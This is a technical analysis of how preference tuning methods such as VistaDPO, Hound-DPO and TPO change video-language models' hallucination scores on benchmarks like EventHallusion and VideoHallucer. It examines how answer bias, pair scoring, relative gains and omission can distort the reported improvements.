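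Other researchers have also tested untuned Video-LLaVA, and their results only partly agree with the VistaDPO table. Liu and colleagues' scores are within 2 points of the table's in every category, which supports its pre-DPO scores. Cai and colleagues report 23.35% for yes-or-no questions and descriptions combined, or 166 correct out of 711. Even if all 166 were yes-or-no answers, yes-or-no accuracy would be 40.6%, about 5 points below the score that Huang and colleagues list.

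Scores in the control category, Misleading, can vary even more. Liu and colleagues measured 50.00% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, while the EventHallusion paper reported 71.57%. That difference of 22 answers is larger than PLLaVA's gain in this category after VistaDPO, though nobody has shown a discrepancy this large for PLLaVA.

Video-LLaVA's 54-point gain on Misleading is much larger than any of these discrepancies outside Mix. The model also gained 20 points on Entire, where another team closely reproduced its starting score. PLLaVA's smaller gains are less certain, and the gains on Mix are too small to interpret.

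Huang and colleagues also used EventHallusion to compare weights for the parts of their loss. If they chose the final weights this way, the VistaDPO scores would be somewhat inflated, because the weights would be tuned to this test. Testing on new videos of rare events would show how much of the gain remains.

### Better data or a better objective?

VistaDPO beat Hound-DPO in every category, but the two differ in both training data and objective, so the category scores cannot show which difference helped with rare events.

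Huang and colleagues separated the two on another test, VideoHallucer. It pairs a basic question with one designed to provoke a hallucination, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. These are the results for Video-LLaVA:

| Training | VideoHallucer score |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.8% |
| Hound-DPO | 29.5% |
| Ordinary DPO on VistaDPO's data | 38.1% |
| VistaDPO's response level only | 39.8% |
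| Response and video levels | 46.6% |
| Response, video and clip levels | 49.4% |
| All five levels | 54.3% |

Replacing Hound-DPO's data accounts for 8.6 of the 24.8 points between Hound-DPO and the full method. Most of the rest came after the researchers added comparisons beyond the response level. This is good evidence that both the data and the objective matter on VideoHallucer. But VideoHallucer does not sort events by how expected they are, so the proportions could be different on Entire. Testing ordinary DPO with VistaDPO's data on the three EventHallusion categories would show whether they are.

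Some of the gain might also come from the new correct answers alone. Ding and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-OneVision, a stronger 7B model. Supervised fine-tuning raised its overall yes-or-no accuracy on EventHallusion from 61.3% to 66.0%, and DPO built from the same examples raised it to 69.9%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore achieved more than half of DPO's improvement without preference pairs. Description accuracy fell slightly with both methods, from 33.2% to 30.7% with supervised fine-tuning and 31.7% with DPO. Ding and colleagues do not break these scores down by category, so we can't tell whether supervised training would help with rare events as much as with ordinary ones.

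### HAVEN scores for models trained with DPO

Gao and colleagues used HAVEN to test the 7B and 34B versions of LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO, both already trained with DPO. They list no scores for either model before DPO, so their results cannot show what DPO changed. The larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one on questions about events that conflict with prior knowledge.

They then used the 7B model as the starting point for a further method, thinking-based DPO, which trains a model to reason before it answers:

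1. An image model that reasons at length answered questions about still images. The researchers repeated each image to form a motionless video and used about 5,000 such examples for supervised fine-tuning.
2. The resulting model answered questions about videos, and people removed or corrected the hallucinated steps in its reasoning.
3. About 3,000 pairs then went into DPO, with the corrected reasoning as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. The loss gave extra weight to the corrected parts.

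The table shows accuracy on HAVEN's event questions. It also includes results for the 7B model when prompted to reason step by step, without further training.

| Model | Conflict with prior | In-context conflict | Capability deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO-34B | 47.42% | 7.67% | 26.92% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO-7B | 49.86% | 12.62% | 41.03% |
| The 7B model, prompted to reason | 50.88% | 34.41% | 37.18% |
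| The 7B model after thinking-based training | 53.37% | 40.84% | 34.61% |

(Gao and colleagues give two sets of category scores for the 7B model. One is identical to the scores of ShareGPT4Video, apparently by mistake, so the table uses the other, which agrees with the model's published total.)

The total score on HAVEN rose substantially, from 45.25% to 52.90%, but relatively little of the improvement came from surprising events. The score on events that conflict with prior knowledge rose only 3.5 points over the whole procedure. The score on questions where the right response is to say there is no answer rose 28 points, and prompting alone could produce most of that gain.

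Scores on objects and scenes that conflict with prior knowledge rose by 8.9 and 12.4 points, more than scores on events did. The supervised examples may be part of the reason, because a motionless video can teach a model to check whether a rose is blue but not to distinguish riding a bicycle from sitting on one.

Gao and colleagues give no scores for the model after supervised fine-tuning but before DPO, so we cannot say how much of the 3.5 points came from preference tuning. We also cannot calculate the difference in gains between expected and unexpected events, because there is no set of expected events.

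### Results on newer base models

Video-LLaVA and PLLaVA are old and weak by current standards, and stronger models may respond differently to the same training. In the VistaDPO table, Hound-DPO lowered the overall score of both models. When Ding and colleagues tuned LLaVA-OneVision on the 17,000 pairs from LLaVA-Hound-DPO, its overall yes-or-no accuracy rose from 61.3% to 66.6%. If it had lost as many answers on Mix as PLLaVA did, it would have had to gain about 87 correct answers on the 216 questions in the other two categories to reach 66.6%. A fall of that size on Mix is therefore unlikely, though Ding and colleagues give no category scores.

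Ordinary DPO also raised the yes-or-no accuracy of another model, LongVA-7B, from 66.5% to 74.6% and its description accuracy from 22.2% to 25.9%. The larger rise on yes-or-no questions resembles the pattern in the older models, but these scores also combine rare and common events.

Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *CounterVid*, tuned Qwen2.5-VL on preference pairs made from generated videos. They report these average scores on EventHallusion:

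| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.4% | 70.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.9% | 66.7% |
| DPO with text preferences | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| DPO with text and visual preferences | 64.4% | 72.5% |

Both forms of DPO beat supervised fine-tuning, which is evidence that the comparisons helped and not just exposure to new material. But the 7B model's improvement is small enough to have come entirely from ordinary videos. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the untuned model got 12 of the 102 Misleading questions wrong, and correcting 10 of them would account for the whole gain. The gain could also have come from rare events, so the average doesn't show which kind of event the model got better at.

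No paper seems to have reported all three categories before and after preference tuning on a newer base model. Such results could not simply repeat Video-LLaVA's pattern, because newer models have little left to gain on Misleading. When Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B without tuning, it got only 4 Misleading questions wrong but 43 of the 114 Entire questions. Tuning could raise its accuracy by at most 4 points on Misleading and by up to 38 on Entire. A large gain in its total score would therefore have to come mostly from videos that contain rare events.

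## How can an overall score hide the difference?

VistaDPO raised Video-LLaVA's overall accuracy on EventHallusion's yes-or-no questions from 46.0% to 67.2%. About three quarters of the test's videos contain a rare event, but more than half of the 21-point gain came from the ordinary videos. Accuracy on the rare-event videos therefore improved by less than the overall gain.

### The size of each category

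When all 409 questions count equally, each category changes the overall score by its number of extra correct answers divided by 409. The counts below follow from the percentages Huang and colleagues published for VistaDPO.

| Category | Questions | Video-LLaVA, correct answers | Points added to total | PLLaVA, correct answers | Points added to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entire | 114 | 35 to 58 (+23) | 5.6 | 52 to 63 (+11) | 2.7 |
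| Mix | 193 | 111 to 120 (+9) | 2.2 | 113 to 120 (+7) | 1.7 |
| Misleading | 102 | 42 to 97 (+55) | 13.4 | 83 to 99 (+16) | 3.9 |
| All | 409 | 188 to 275 (+87) | 21.3 | 248 to 282 (+34) | 8.3 |

Misleading questions make up 25% of the total but accounted for 63% of Video-LLaVA's gain (55 of 87) and 47% of PLLaVA's (16 of 34). Entire questions make up 28% of the total and accounted for 26% of Video-LLaVA's gain and 32% of PLLaVA's.

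Two models with nearly the same overall score can also have very different strengths. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the untuned Qwen3-VL-4B scored 66.0% overall, about a point below the tuned Video-LLaVA. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 15 points higher on Entire and 12 points lower on Mix.

The weights can even determine whether a method appears to help. Hound-DPO lowered Video-LLaVA's overall score by 12.7 points because the model lost 81 correct answers on Mix and gained only 29 in the other two categories. Mix makes up 47% of the questions. If it made up less than about 24%, and the other two categories stayed in the same proportion to each other, the same category scores would produce an overall gain.

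Cai and colleagues pool the 409 yes-or-no answers with 302 descriptions of Entire and Mix videos, which cuts the weight of Misleading in the overall score from 25% to 14%. By that measure, the same answers would give VistaDPO a gain of about 14 points on Video-LLaVA instead of 21.

### What a model could score by always answering "No"

The correct answer is "No" for every Misleading question and most Entire questions. In one exception, Zhang and colleagues ask whether a man in a black T-shirt is driving a white car, and in the clip he is. In Mix, "No" is wrong whenever the question asks if anything unexpected happened.

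ShareGPT4Video answers "Yes" to almost every question, so the number it gets wrong is roughly the number whose correct answer is "No". It got 7 of the 102 Misleading questions right, 13 of the 114 Entire questions and 131 of the 193 Mix questions, which suggests about 95, 100 and 60 "No" answers respectively. A program that always answered "No" would then get about 260 of the 409 questions right, or 64%. This estimate could be off by several points, because ShareGPT4Video doesn't always answer "Yes" and some of its answers begin with neither word. Still, such a program would easily beat the untuned Video-LLaVA and would probably come close to the version tuned with VistaDPO.

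The tuned model did not get its score by always answering "No", which would have gotten nearly 90% of the Entire questions right. It got about half of them right, and it improved slightly on Mix. But a program that ignores the video could get a similar total, so the total alone is weak evidence of better video understanding.

### Why did Mix scores collapse after Hound-DPO?

After Hound-DPO, both models fell sharply on Mix but improved on Entire and Misleading. A stronger tendency to answer "No" would explain the direction of these changes, but it does not explain their sizes very well. If Video-LLaVA had started to answer "No" to most questions, its accuracy on Entire should have risen far above 36%.

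The first-word scoring rule is another possible explanation, because it counts "A woman falls off her board" as wrong even though that answer reports the accident. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues list how often each model began its answer with one of the two words. The untuned Video-LLaVA always did and PLLaVA did 99.5% of the time, so any such problem must have appeared during tuning. Tuning could plausibly have this effect, because Hound-DPO trains on open questions with full-sentence answers.

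However, if answers had generally stopped beginning with "Yes" or "No", all three category scores would have fallen. The format problem would have to be concentrated in Mix, where the question about anything unexpected may prompt a sentence in reply. VideoChat2 may have had the same problem, since answers that began with neither word could also explain the large gap between its two published Mix scores.

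A third possibility is that tuning strengthened the models' expectation of ordinary events. A model that relies on this expectation would do unusually badly on Mix. It would answer "No" when asked if anything unexpected happened and "Yes" when asked if the woman paddled during the entire video. Both answers are wrong, so its score would be close to zero. But the same tendency should also have lowered the models' scores on Entire, and those rose slightly.

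No single explanation fits all the numbers, so a combination is likely. Researchers could resolve much of the uncertainty by counting the answers that begin with neither word and scoring the two kinds of Mix question separately. Until they do, the drop in Mix scores is not good evidence that Hound-DPO made either model worse at recognising accidents.

### VideoHallucer and the threshold for "Yes"

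VideoHallucer makes it easier to tell real improvement from a habit of favoring one answer. In each of its pairs, "Yes" is correct for the basic question and "No" for the hallucinated one. In one pair about a kebab video, the basic question is whether the cook should skewer potato, lemon and shrimp, which the video shows. The hallucinated question is about grilling the kebabs, a normal step that the video doesn't show.

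A model that became more inclined to say "No" would lose accuracy on basic questions and gain it on hallucinated ones. This happened to both models with Hound-DPO:

| Model | Basic | Hallucinated | Both correct | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, untuned | 95.1% | 20.3% | 17.8% | 0.82 |
| Video-LLaVA, Hound-DPO | 83.4% | 43.0% | 29.5% | 0.79 |
| Video-LLaVA, VistaDPO | 98.2% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 2.47 |
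| PLLaVA, untuned | 75.1% | 55.5% | 38.1% | 0.82 |
| PLLaVA, Hound-DPO | 69.3% | 58.1% | 36.2% | 0.71 |
| PLLaVA, VistaDPO | 82.5% | 72.1% | 57.8% | 1.52 |

The first three columns of scores come from Huang and colleagues. The last applies a standard measure from signal detection theory, which treats each answer as a comparison between the evidence for "Yes" and a threshold. If $B$ is accuracy on basic questions and $H$ is accuracy on hallucinated ones, then

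$$
d' = z(B) - z(1-H)
$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of question apart has a $d'$ of 0, however often it says "Yes". The formula assumes that the evidence for each kind of question follows a bell curve of the same width, so small differences mean little.

For Video-LLaVA, Hound-DPO more than doubled accuracy on hallucinated questions while $d'$ stayed about the same. A higher threshold for saying "Yes" is enough to explain this change. VistaDPO tripled $d'$ and improved accuracy on both kinds of question, so a shift toward "No" can't fully explain its gain on VideoHallucer.

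*No Place to Hide* (2026) measures a model's bias toward "Yes" as the share of questions it answers with "Yes" minus the share whose correct answer is "Yes". Assuming that every answer was "Yes" or "No", the untuned Video-LLaVA said "Yes" 37 percentage points too often. The excess was 20 points after Hound-DPO and 17 after VistaDPO. Both methods corrected much of this bias, but only VistaDPO also made the model much better at telling questions whose answer is "Yes" from those whose answer is "No".

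If a model must answer both questions in a pair correctly to get credit, it gains nothing by always giving the same answer. *ELV-Halluc* (2026) explains that a guesser gets half of all single yes-or-no questions right, and that adding a question with the opposite answer makes lucky guesses less useful. (Independent guesses would get a quarter of the pairs right.) But the pair score still depends on the model's threshold for saying "Yes". The untuned Video-LLaVA said "Yes" so often that it rarely got both questions right. Hound-DPO made its answers more balanced, and its pair score rose by almost 12 points even though $d'$ did not rise.

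Ding and colleagues report a similar case for LLaVA-OneVision. Their simpler method, VDPO, which uses altered videos, lowered accuracy on basic questions from 84.1% to 75.5% and raised it on hallucinated ones from 60.8% to 67.9%. Average accuracy therefore fell slightly, yet the pair score rose from 48.5% to 51.1%. PaMi-VDPO, which gives more weight to the altered clips that change the output most, lost only 1.3 points on basic questions and gained 9.1 on hallucinated ones, and its pair score reached 53.8%.

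Newer systems can show the opposite pattern. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five systems, including EVA, which finds the relevant part of a video before answering. EVA had the highest basic score, 88.25%, but the lowest hallucinated score, 45.83%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest basic score, 74.58%, but the highest pair score, 49.58%. Ranking these two systems by basic score alone would put them in the wrong order for hallucination.

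Models can also guess the answers to some pairs from the text alone. In *ARGUS*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o part of VideoHallucer without any video, and it got both answers right in 32.5% of pairs overall and 61.3% in one subcategory. Video-LLaVA with Hound-DPO had the videos and got 29.5% of pairs right on the full test. The 32.5% and 29.5% scores cover different sets of questions, but they suggest that a model can get around 30% of pairs right with little or no visual information.

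### Yes-or-no answers and descriptions

A model can confirm a fact when asked and still get it wrong when it writes a caption. Rawal and colleagues mention a clip for which LLaVA-OneVision-7B correctly confirmed that there was one chameleon, then described two in its caption. An average of question and caption scores can therefore rise while the captions get worse.

Ordinary DPO did this in Ding and colleagues' main comparison. They trained LLaVA-OneVision with several methods on the same roughly 10,000 examples and tested it on EventHallusion:

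| Training | Yes or no | Descriptions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 61.3% | 33.2% | 47.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.0% | 30.7% | 48.4% |
| DPO | 69.9% | 31.7% | 50.8% |
| VDPO | 67.2% | 32.7% | 50.0% |
| PaMi-VDPO | 67.9% | 38.5% | 53.2% |

Ordinary DPO had the best yes-or-no score, and its average rose by 3.5 points even though its descriptions became slightly less accurate. PaMi-VDPO improved by 6.6 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.3 on descriptions. A developer who tested only yes-or-no answers would choose ordinary DPO, but PaMi-VDPO would be the better choice for describing camera footage.

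The clip of the man asleep on a gym floor shows why descriptions are harder than yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question has to name something, such as exercising, and a model can correctly answer "No" without recognising that the man is asleep. When describing the clip without that hint, the model tuned with DPO wrote about stretching, which Ding and colleagues attribute to a learned association between gyms and exercise. The PaMi-VDPO model's description mentions rest but not sleep, so a stricter judge than GPT-4o could have rejected it too.

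The drop in DPO's description score is small and may be due to chance. The scores that Ding and colleagues list for other models match those from the earlier version of EventHallusion, which had 397 descriptions. If they used the same set for their own models, DPO produced about 6 fewer correct descriptions and PaMi-VDPO about 21 more. That set includes 95 ordinary videos from Misleading, so some of PaMi-VDPO's extra correct descriptions may be of common events.

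DPO does not always make descriptions worse, either. When Ding and colleagues tuned the same model on the LLaVA-Hound-DPO pairs, its description score rose from 33.2% to 34.8%, and LongVA-7B's rose too. In all three of their DPO experiments, however, yes-or-no accuracy improved more than descriptions did, by 4 to 10 points. A tuned model's yes-or-no score therefore probably overstates how much its descriptions have improved. The averages that Poppi and colleagues report for CounterVid cover an even wider range of formats, including sorting tasks and short written answers.

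### Leaving the event out

A description can also become more accurate by leaving out detail. If a woman falls off her paddle board, "She paddles calmly to the shore" is a hallucination, while "There is a woman on a paddle board" is true. Neither mentions that she fell. A test that counts only false statements would give a model a higher score for replacing the first description with the second.

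Rawal and colleagues point out that an empty caption contains no false statements at all, so ARGUS has two scores. It uses 500 videos with detailed human captions, which average 477 words. The procedure for the hallucination cost is as follows:

1. The model describes the video in detail.
2. GPT-4o compares each sentence with the human caption. It marks the sentence as a summary, a visual description or an action, and decides whether the human caption supports it.
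3. Each unsupported sentence adds 1 to the penalty. Correct actions told in the wrong order add 0.1 for each reversed pair.
4. The researchers divide the penalty by the largest one possible for that caption and multiply by 100.

For a caption with $n$ sentences, $d$ of them supported actions, the largest possible penalty is

$$
(n-d) + 0.1 \cdot \frac{d(d-1)}{2}
$$

To measure the omission cost, the automatic judge reverses the roles and checks whether the model's caption supports each sentence in the human caption. People agreed with the judge on 91% of a sample of its judgments.

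The hallucination cost can differ from the share of unsupported sentences in a caption. Suppose a ten-sentence caption has four correct actions in the right order, two correct visual descriptions and four unsupported claims. The cost is $4/6.6$, or 61%, although only 40% of the sentences are unsupported. If the model dropped all four correct actions, the share of unsupported sentences would rise from 40% to 67%, but the cost would rise only from 61% to 67%. So the hallucination cost penalises a model only slightly for leaving out actions it recognised, and only the omission cost penalises this properly.

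LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a hallucination cost of 59% without DPO and 45% with it, the lowest among the 18 open models. But the DPO version had an omission cost of 85%. Rawal and colleagues suggest that this version avoids uncertain content and often misses important details.

This is only weak evidence that DPO caused the omissions. Rawal and colleagues plot the untuned model's omission cost without giving the number, so the size of any increase is unclear. High omission costs are also common. Gong and colleagues ran ARGUS on five systems and found omission costs between 81.6% and 83.6%, while hallucination costs ranged from 51% to 66%. Across the 23 models that Rawal and colleagues tested, those that hallucinated less also tended to omit less (correlation 0.65). Reducing false statements therefore doesn't have to increase omissions, though it can for a particular model.

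ARGUS does not sort missing sentences by how expected they are, so a model can receive the same penalty for omitting the colour of the paddle board as for omitting the fall. EventHallusion's descriptions are more useful here because the judge checks whether they include the rare event. In one Mix video, a beluga suddenly opens its mouth and scares a child. Video-LLaVA described a whale swimming smoothly while a man took pictures. If tuning removed the invented photographer, the description would contain one fewer hallucination, but it would still fail because it omits the scare. But the score does not show whether a failed description omits the rare event or replaces it with a common one.

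### Relative gains from a low base

Researchers often report an improvement as a percentage of the starting score, which makes gains from low scores look large. With VistaDPO, Video-LLaVA's accuracy on hallucinated questions rose from 20.3% to 64.4%. Huang and colleagues list this 44-point increase as a gain of 217.2%. PLLaVA's score for describing Mix videos improved by 100%, from 3.1% to 6.2%, but this means only that 12 of its 193 descriptions were correct instead of 6.

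Relative gains can also reverse the comparison between rare and ordinary events. These are PLLaVA's yes-or-no results with VistaDPO:

| Measure of improvement | Entire | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 45.6% to 55.3% | 81.4% to 97.1% |
| Relative gain | 21.3% | 19.3% |
| Gain in percentage points | 10 | 16 |
| Share of errors removed | 18% | 84% |

Tuning helped slightly more with rare events by relative gain, but more with ordinary videos by the other two measures. The starting scores cause this reversal, because even a perfect score on Misleading would have been a relative gain of only 23%.

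A small error in a low starting score can also distort the relative gain. Huang and colleagues list PLLaVA's overall description score as rising from 6.1% to 12.7%, a relative gain of 108.2%. But its category scores before tuning correspond to 24 correct descriptions out of 302, or 7.9%. The listed 6.1% matches 24 out of 397, so the denominator was apparently the total number of videos, including those without a description score. If the starting score were 7.9%, the relative gain would be about 60%.

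In their introduction, Huang and colleagues report average improvements of 53.92% over Video-LLaVA and 26.42% over PLLaVA. Each is the simple average of 19 relative gains, covering hallucination, general questions and captioning. For Video-LLaVA, two gains from VideoHallucer make up 41% of the sum, and one of them is an overall score that already depends on the other. Without these two gains, the average would be 35%. The two gains for Entire, the only category made up wholly of rare events, make up 14% of the sum.

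## Does temporal preference optimisation help when events come in an unexpected order?

No published result shows whether TPO helps when events come in an unexpected order. It raises scores on general long-video tests by 0.3 to 2.9 points, but its preference pairs train a model to find the part of a video that answers a question. None of the pairs rearranges events, so any improvement on unusual orders would be a side effect. VistaDPO's test on reversed videos and the DPO experiment in *ELV-Halluc* are more relevant, but neither separates expected from unexpected orders.

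### How TPO makes its pairs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models*, tuned two open models, LongVA-7B and LLaVA-Video-7B. For LongVA, they collected 8,000 videos from the internet and made 10,000 pairs in five steps:

1. They sampled a segment from a video, and an image model, CogVLM2, captioned each of its frames.
2. GPT-4o-mini turned the captions into questions about the segment.
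3. LongVA answered each question from the segment's frames. This became the preferred answer.
4. LongVA answered the question again from worse frames, which gave the rejected answer. Half of these clips were irrelevant (frames from the rest of the video) and half were incomplete (a random subset of the segment's frames).
5. GPT-4o-mini checked both answers against the captions, without the frames. It dropped a pair if the rejected answer was better, the preferred answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous.

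For LLaVA-Video, they took 10,000 questions from that model's own fine-tuning data and used only incomplete clips.

The loss adds a supervised term to DPO:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid v,x)\bigr]
$$

The constant $\alpha$ is 0.5 for LongVA and 1 for LLaVA-Video. The added term raises the probability of the preferred answer, which DPO alone can lower. TPO's pairs are preferences between text answers, so a rule that ignores the video can still reduce the loss. Training updates the connector and the language model but not the vision encoder, so TPO cannot recover motion that the encoder fails to capture.

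### Gains by base model

| Model | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME, no subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongVA-7B, untuned | 51.3% | 58.8% | 52.6% |
| LongVA-7B, supervised on the preferred answers | 52.7% | 58.9% | 53.9% |
| LongVA-7B, Hound-DPO recipe on the same videos | 52.6% | 59.3% | 53.7% |
| LongVA-7B, TPO | 54.2% | 61.7% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, untuned | 58.2% | 70.8% | 63.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, TPO | 60.1% | 71.1% | 65.6% |

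Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers gave LongVA about half of TPO's gain on LongVideoBench and Video-MME, but almost none of its gain on MLVU. The rejected answers therefore seem to have helped.

However, the MLVU gain depends heavily on the mix of pairs. LongVA scored 58.7% when all the rejected answers came from incomplete clips and 58.5% when all came from irrelevant clips, both slightly below the untuned model. Only mixtures of the two helped, and an even split did best. Li and colleagues compared five ratios on the same three tests they use for their main results, so the 61.7% may partly reflect picking the ratio that happened to score best on those tests.

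### What the pairs teach

Suppose one scene in a long video shows a girl sitting on a stationary bicycle, and the question is what she does on it. Without that scene, the model will probably guess that she rides, and this guess becomes the rejected answer. If she does ride, the preferred answer agrees with it. When the two answers are identical, they cancel in the DPO loss, which stays at 0.693 and provides no gradient. If she sits still and the model recognises this when it sees the scene, the pair favours the correct answer over the expected one. TPO might therefore pick out surprising events without anyone labelling them.

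How far this goes depends on how strong the prior is. Take 1,000 invented questions, 900 about expected events and 100 about surprising ones. With the right segment, the model answers 95% of the first group and 40% of the second correctly. Without it, the model names the expected event 80% of the time and some other wrong event otherwise. A useful pair has a correct preferred answer and a wrong rejected one:

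- **Expected events:** 900 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 171 useful pairs.
- **Surprising events:** 100 × 0.40 = 40 useful pairs, because every guess is wrong.

Surprising events make up 10% of the questions and 19% of the useful pairs. In the other 81%, the expected answer is the preferred one, so a model could lower its loss by favouring expected events. Surprising events would make up more than half of the useful pairs only if the model named the expected event more than about 95% of the time without the segment.

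Experiments by Gong and colleagues support the premise that a model can often answer without the relevant segment. They gave three video systems clips from different parts of long videos. The systems answered 47% to 49% of the questions correctly from the right segment and 27% to 31% from a clip with none of the evidence, though some of the latter answers may have been lucky guesses. Dropping three quarters of the frames from the right segment made little difference, while replacing them with frames from elsewhere in the same video did more harm. If the same is true of TPO's clips, the model will still answer correctly from many incomplete clips, producing weak preference pairs.

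Rejected answers also contain errors that have little to do with a prior. Li and colleagues print three examples:

- Asked for the quote below a mural, the model without the relevant frames gave "Forward, Warrior!", a phrase from another frame.
- Asked about a diagram of French wine categories, it gave a plausible list with some wrong names.
- Asked to describe an exercise routine from fewer frames, it left out most of the exercises.

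Only the wine answer looks like a guess from the prior.

### Do the filters favour surprising events?

The filters remove pairs ranked the wrong way round, but they don't remove pairs whose answers are equally good, and none of them depends on how expected an event is. Without filtering, LongVA gained only 1.0 to 1.3 points on the three tests, so filtering matters, but this result doesn't test the argument about surprising events.

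The filter could discard some of the most useful pairs because, like LLaVA-Hound-DPO's judge, it relies on captions. If CogVLM2's single-frame captions describe the girl as riding, GPT-4o-mini will mark "She sits still" as wrong and drop the pair.

TPO may also make a model less likely to answer that it lacks evidence. During training, a model given an irrelevant clip can sensibly answer that the video doesn't show the event, and TPO then lowers the probability of that answer. In one test example, the untuned LongVA answered that a video gave no figure for a rise in doughnut sales, while the tuned model correctly answered 29%. The same change would hurt performance on questions that the video doesn't answer.

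Li and colleagues have released their pairs and trained models, so other researchers could test this argument. They could ask the untuned LongVA each question without the video, sort the pairs by whether its answer matches the preferred one, and train separately on equal numbers of pairs from each group. If the argument is right, the pairs that didn't match should help more with surprising events.

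### What the three benchmarks measure

None of the three benchmarks labels events by how expected they are. MLVU has separate tasks for spotting anomalies in surveillance footage and for putting actions in order, but Li and colleagues report only its average. They split the Video-MME results by length, and TPO raised LongVA's score by 2.0 points on short videos, 4.4 on medium ones and 1.2 on long ones. On the short videos, supervised fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than TPO (63.7% against 63.1%), so the gains are weak evidence that TPO helps with brief clips like those in EventHallusion.

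Li and colleagues also hid single images in a three-hour video and asked about them, and the tuned LongVA found them more reliably. These images are out of place, but the test has only five questions, each about the image itself, so the model doesn't need to track the order of events or overcome a guess about what usually happens.

A video benchmark may not require a model to track order at all. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared three models on eight benchmarks, including Video-MME, with the frames in forward, reversed and shuffled order. Sensitivity to order varied greatly, with Vinoground, TempCompass and TVBench among the more sensitive benchmarks and VITATECS extremely insensitive. A higher score on an insensitive benchmark would not show whether a model had become better at tracking order.

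### Real details in the wrong part of the video

The mistake about the mural is the kind that *ELV-Halluc* measures, where a model recognises a real detail but attaches it to the wrong event. The benchmark uses 200 YouTube videos that average 11 minutes and contain several separate events, such as the items in a news broadcast. For each selected event there are three captions:

- The true caption.
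- A caption with a detail moved from another event in the same video.
- A caption with an invented detail that appears nowhere in the video.

The model has to accept the true caption and reject the false one to get credit for a pair. If $A_{\text{in}}$ is accuracy on pairs with a moved detail and $A_{\text{out}}$ is accuracy on pairs with an invented one, the researchers estimate the share of errors due to misplaced details as

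$$
\text{SAH ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{out}} - A_{\text{in}}}{1 - A_{\text{in}}}
$$

SAH stands for semantic aggregation hallucination, their name for this error. A lower ratio is better, provided that accuracy has not collapsed.

They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on 148 other videos. The prompt asked for a caption of a given stretch of video, with the true caption as the preferred answer and a false one as the rejected answer. The last two columns here follow from the published average and ratio:

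| Training | Average accuracy | SAH ratio | Moved details | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 15.9% | 8.3% | 12.3% | 19.5% |
| 4,000 pairs with moved details | 16.2% | 6.0% | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| 4,000 pairs with invented details | 16.0% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| All 8,000 pairs | 16.4% | 8.4% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

The abstract reports a 27.7% reduction in the ratio and mentions the full set of 8,000 pairs, but the reduction came from the 4,000 pairs with moved details and disappeared when the researchers used all 8,000. The 27.7% is a relative figure, equal to 2.3 points.

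After training on moved details, the model got about 22 more pairs right when the detail was moved and about 12 fewer right when it was invented, out of 1,600 pairs of each kind. The gap between the two accuracies narrowed, but roughly a third of the narrowing came from doing worse on invented details. Changes this small could be due to chance, depending on how many other answers switched between right and wrong. All the accuracies are below the 25% that guessing independently on each caption would produce, because the models tend to give both captions in a pair the same answer.

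Still, the model might learn more from moved details than from invented ones, because a detail moved from another event is false in one caption but true in another. A general preference for or against it therefore does not help much. An invented detail appears only in rejected captions, so the model can learn to avoid it without using the video.

The ratio can mislead when accuracy is very low. A model that accepts every caption gets a ratio of zero, which looks perfect. *EVA* (2026) reports a ratio of 5% for its video agent and the highest accuracy of the models it compares. When Gong and colleagues tested EVA, they measured a ratio of −0.5% but an accuracy of only 0.6%.

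This experiment concerns where details belong in a video, and neither the true nor the false placement has to be surprising. But it does show that scores on the TPO benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model places details. Across models from three families, *ELV-Halluc* found that the SAH ratio, with its sign reversed so that higher meant better, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with a test of locating events in time, but only 0.10 with Video-MME and 0.13 with MLVU. TPO could therefore raise a model's scores on Video-MME and MLVU without making it much better at putting events in the right place.

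### VistaDPO on reversed videos

Huang and colleagues tested order more directly. They took VideoHallucer's questions about time, which ask when an event happens, which of two events comes first, or which lasts longer, then reversed every video and changed the answers to match. They describe the drop in accuracy as significant for the untuned Video-LLaVA and the Hound-DPO version, but minor for VistaDPO. They plot the drops without giving the numbers.

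The size of a drop is hard to interpret without the starting score. Suppose reversing a video swaps the correct answer between "Yes" and "No", and a model gives the same answer in both directions. If it scored 80% on the original videos, it will score 20% on the reversed ones, but if it scored 50%, its score won't change. Pair accuracy over the two directions would be a fairer measure.

The questions about duration are a useful control, because reversing a video doesn't change how long an event lasts. Yet the scores of Video-LLaVA and the Hound-DPO version dropped significantly on these too. So reversal seems to have caused some errors unrelated to order, perhaps because movements are harder to recognise backwards. VistaDPO's smaller drop may be partly due to better handling of unusual footage.

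### Sensitivity to order or familiarity with reversal?

A model trained on reversed videos could learn to recognise signs of reversal, such as people walking backwards. It could then give the opposite of its usual answer and do well on the order questions without working out what happened first. This shortcut would fail on the duration questions, so if the model's score on those fell only slightly, that would be evidence against the shortcut.

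It isn't entirely clear whether VistaDPO trained on reversed videos. Its main method uses unrelated videos as the rejected ones, but Huang and colleagues also tried others for the video-level comparison and report these scores:

| Rejected video | Score |
|---|---|
| The original in reverse | 67.2% |
| A random video | 54.3% |
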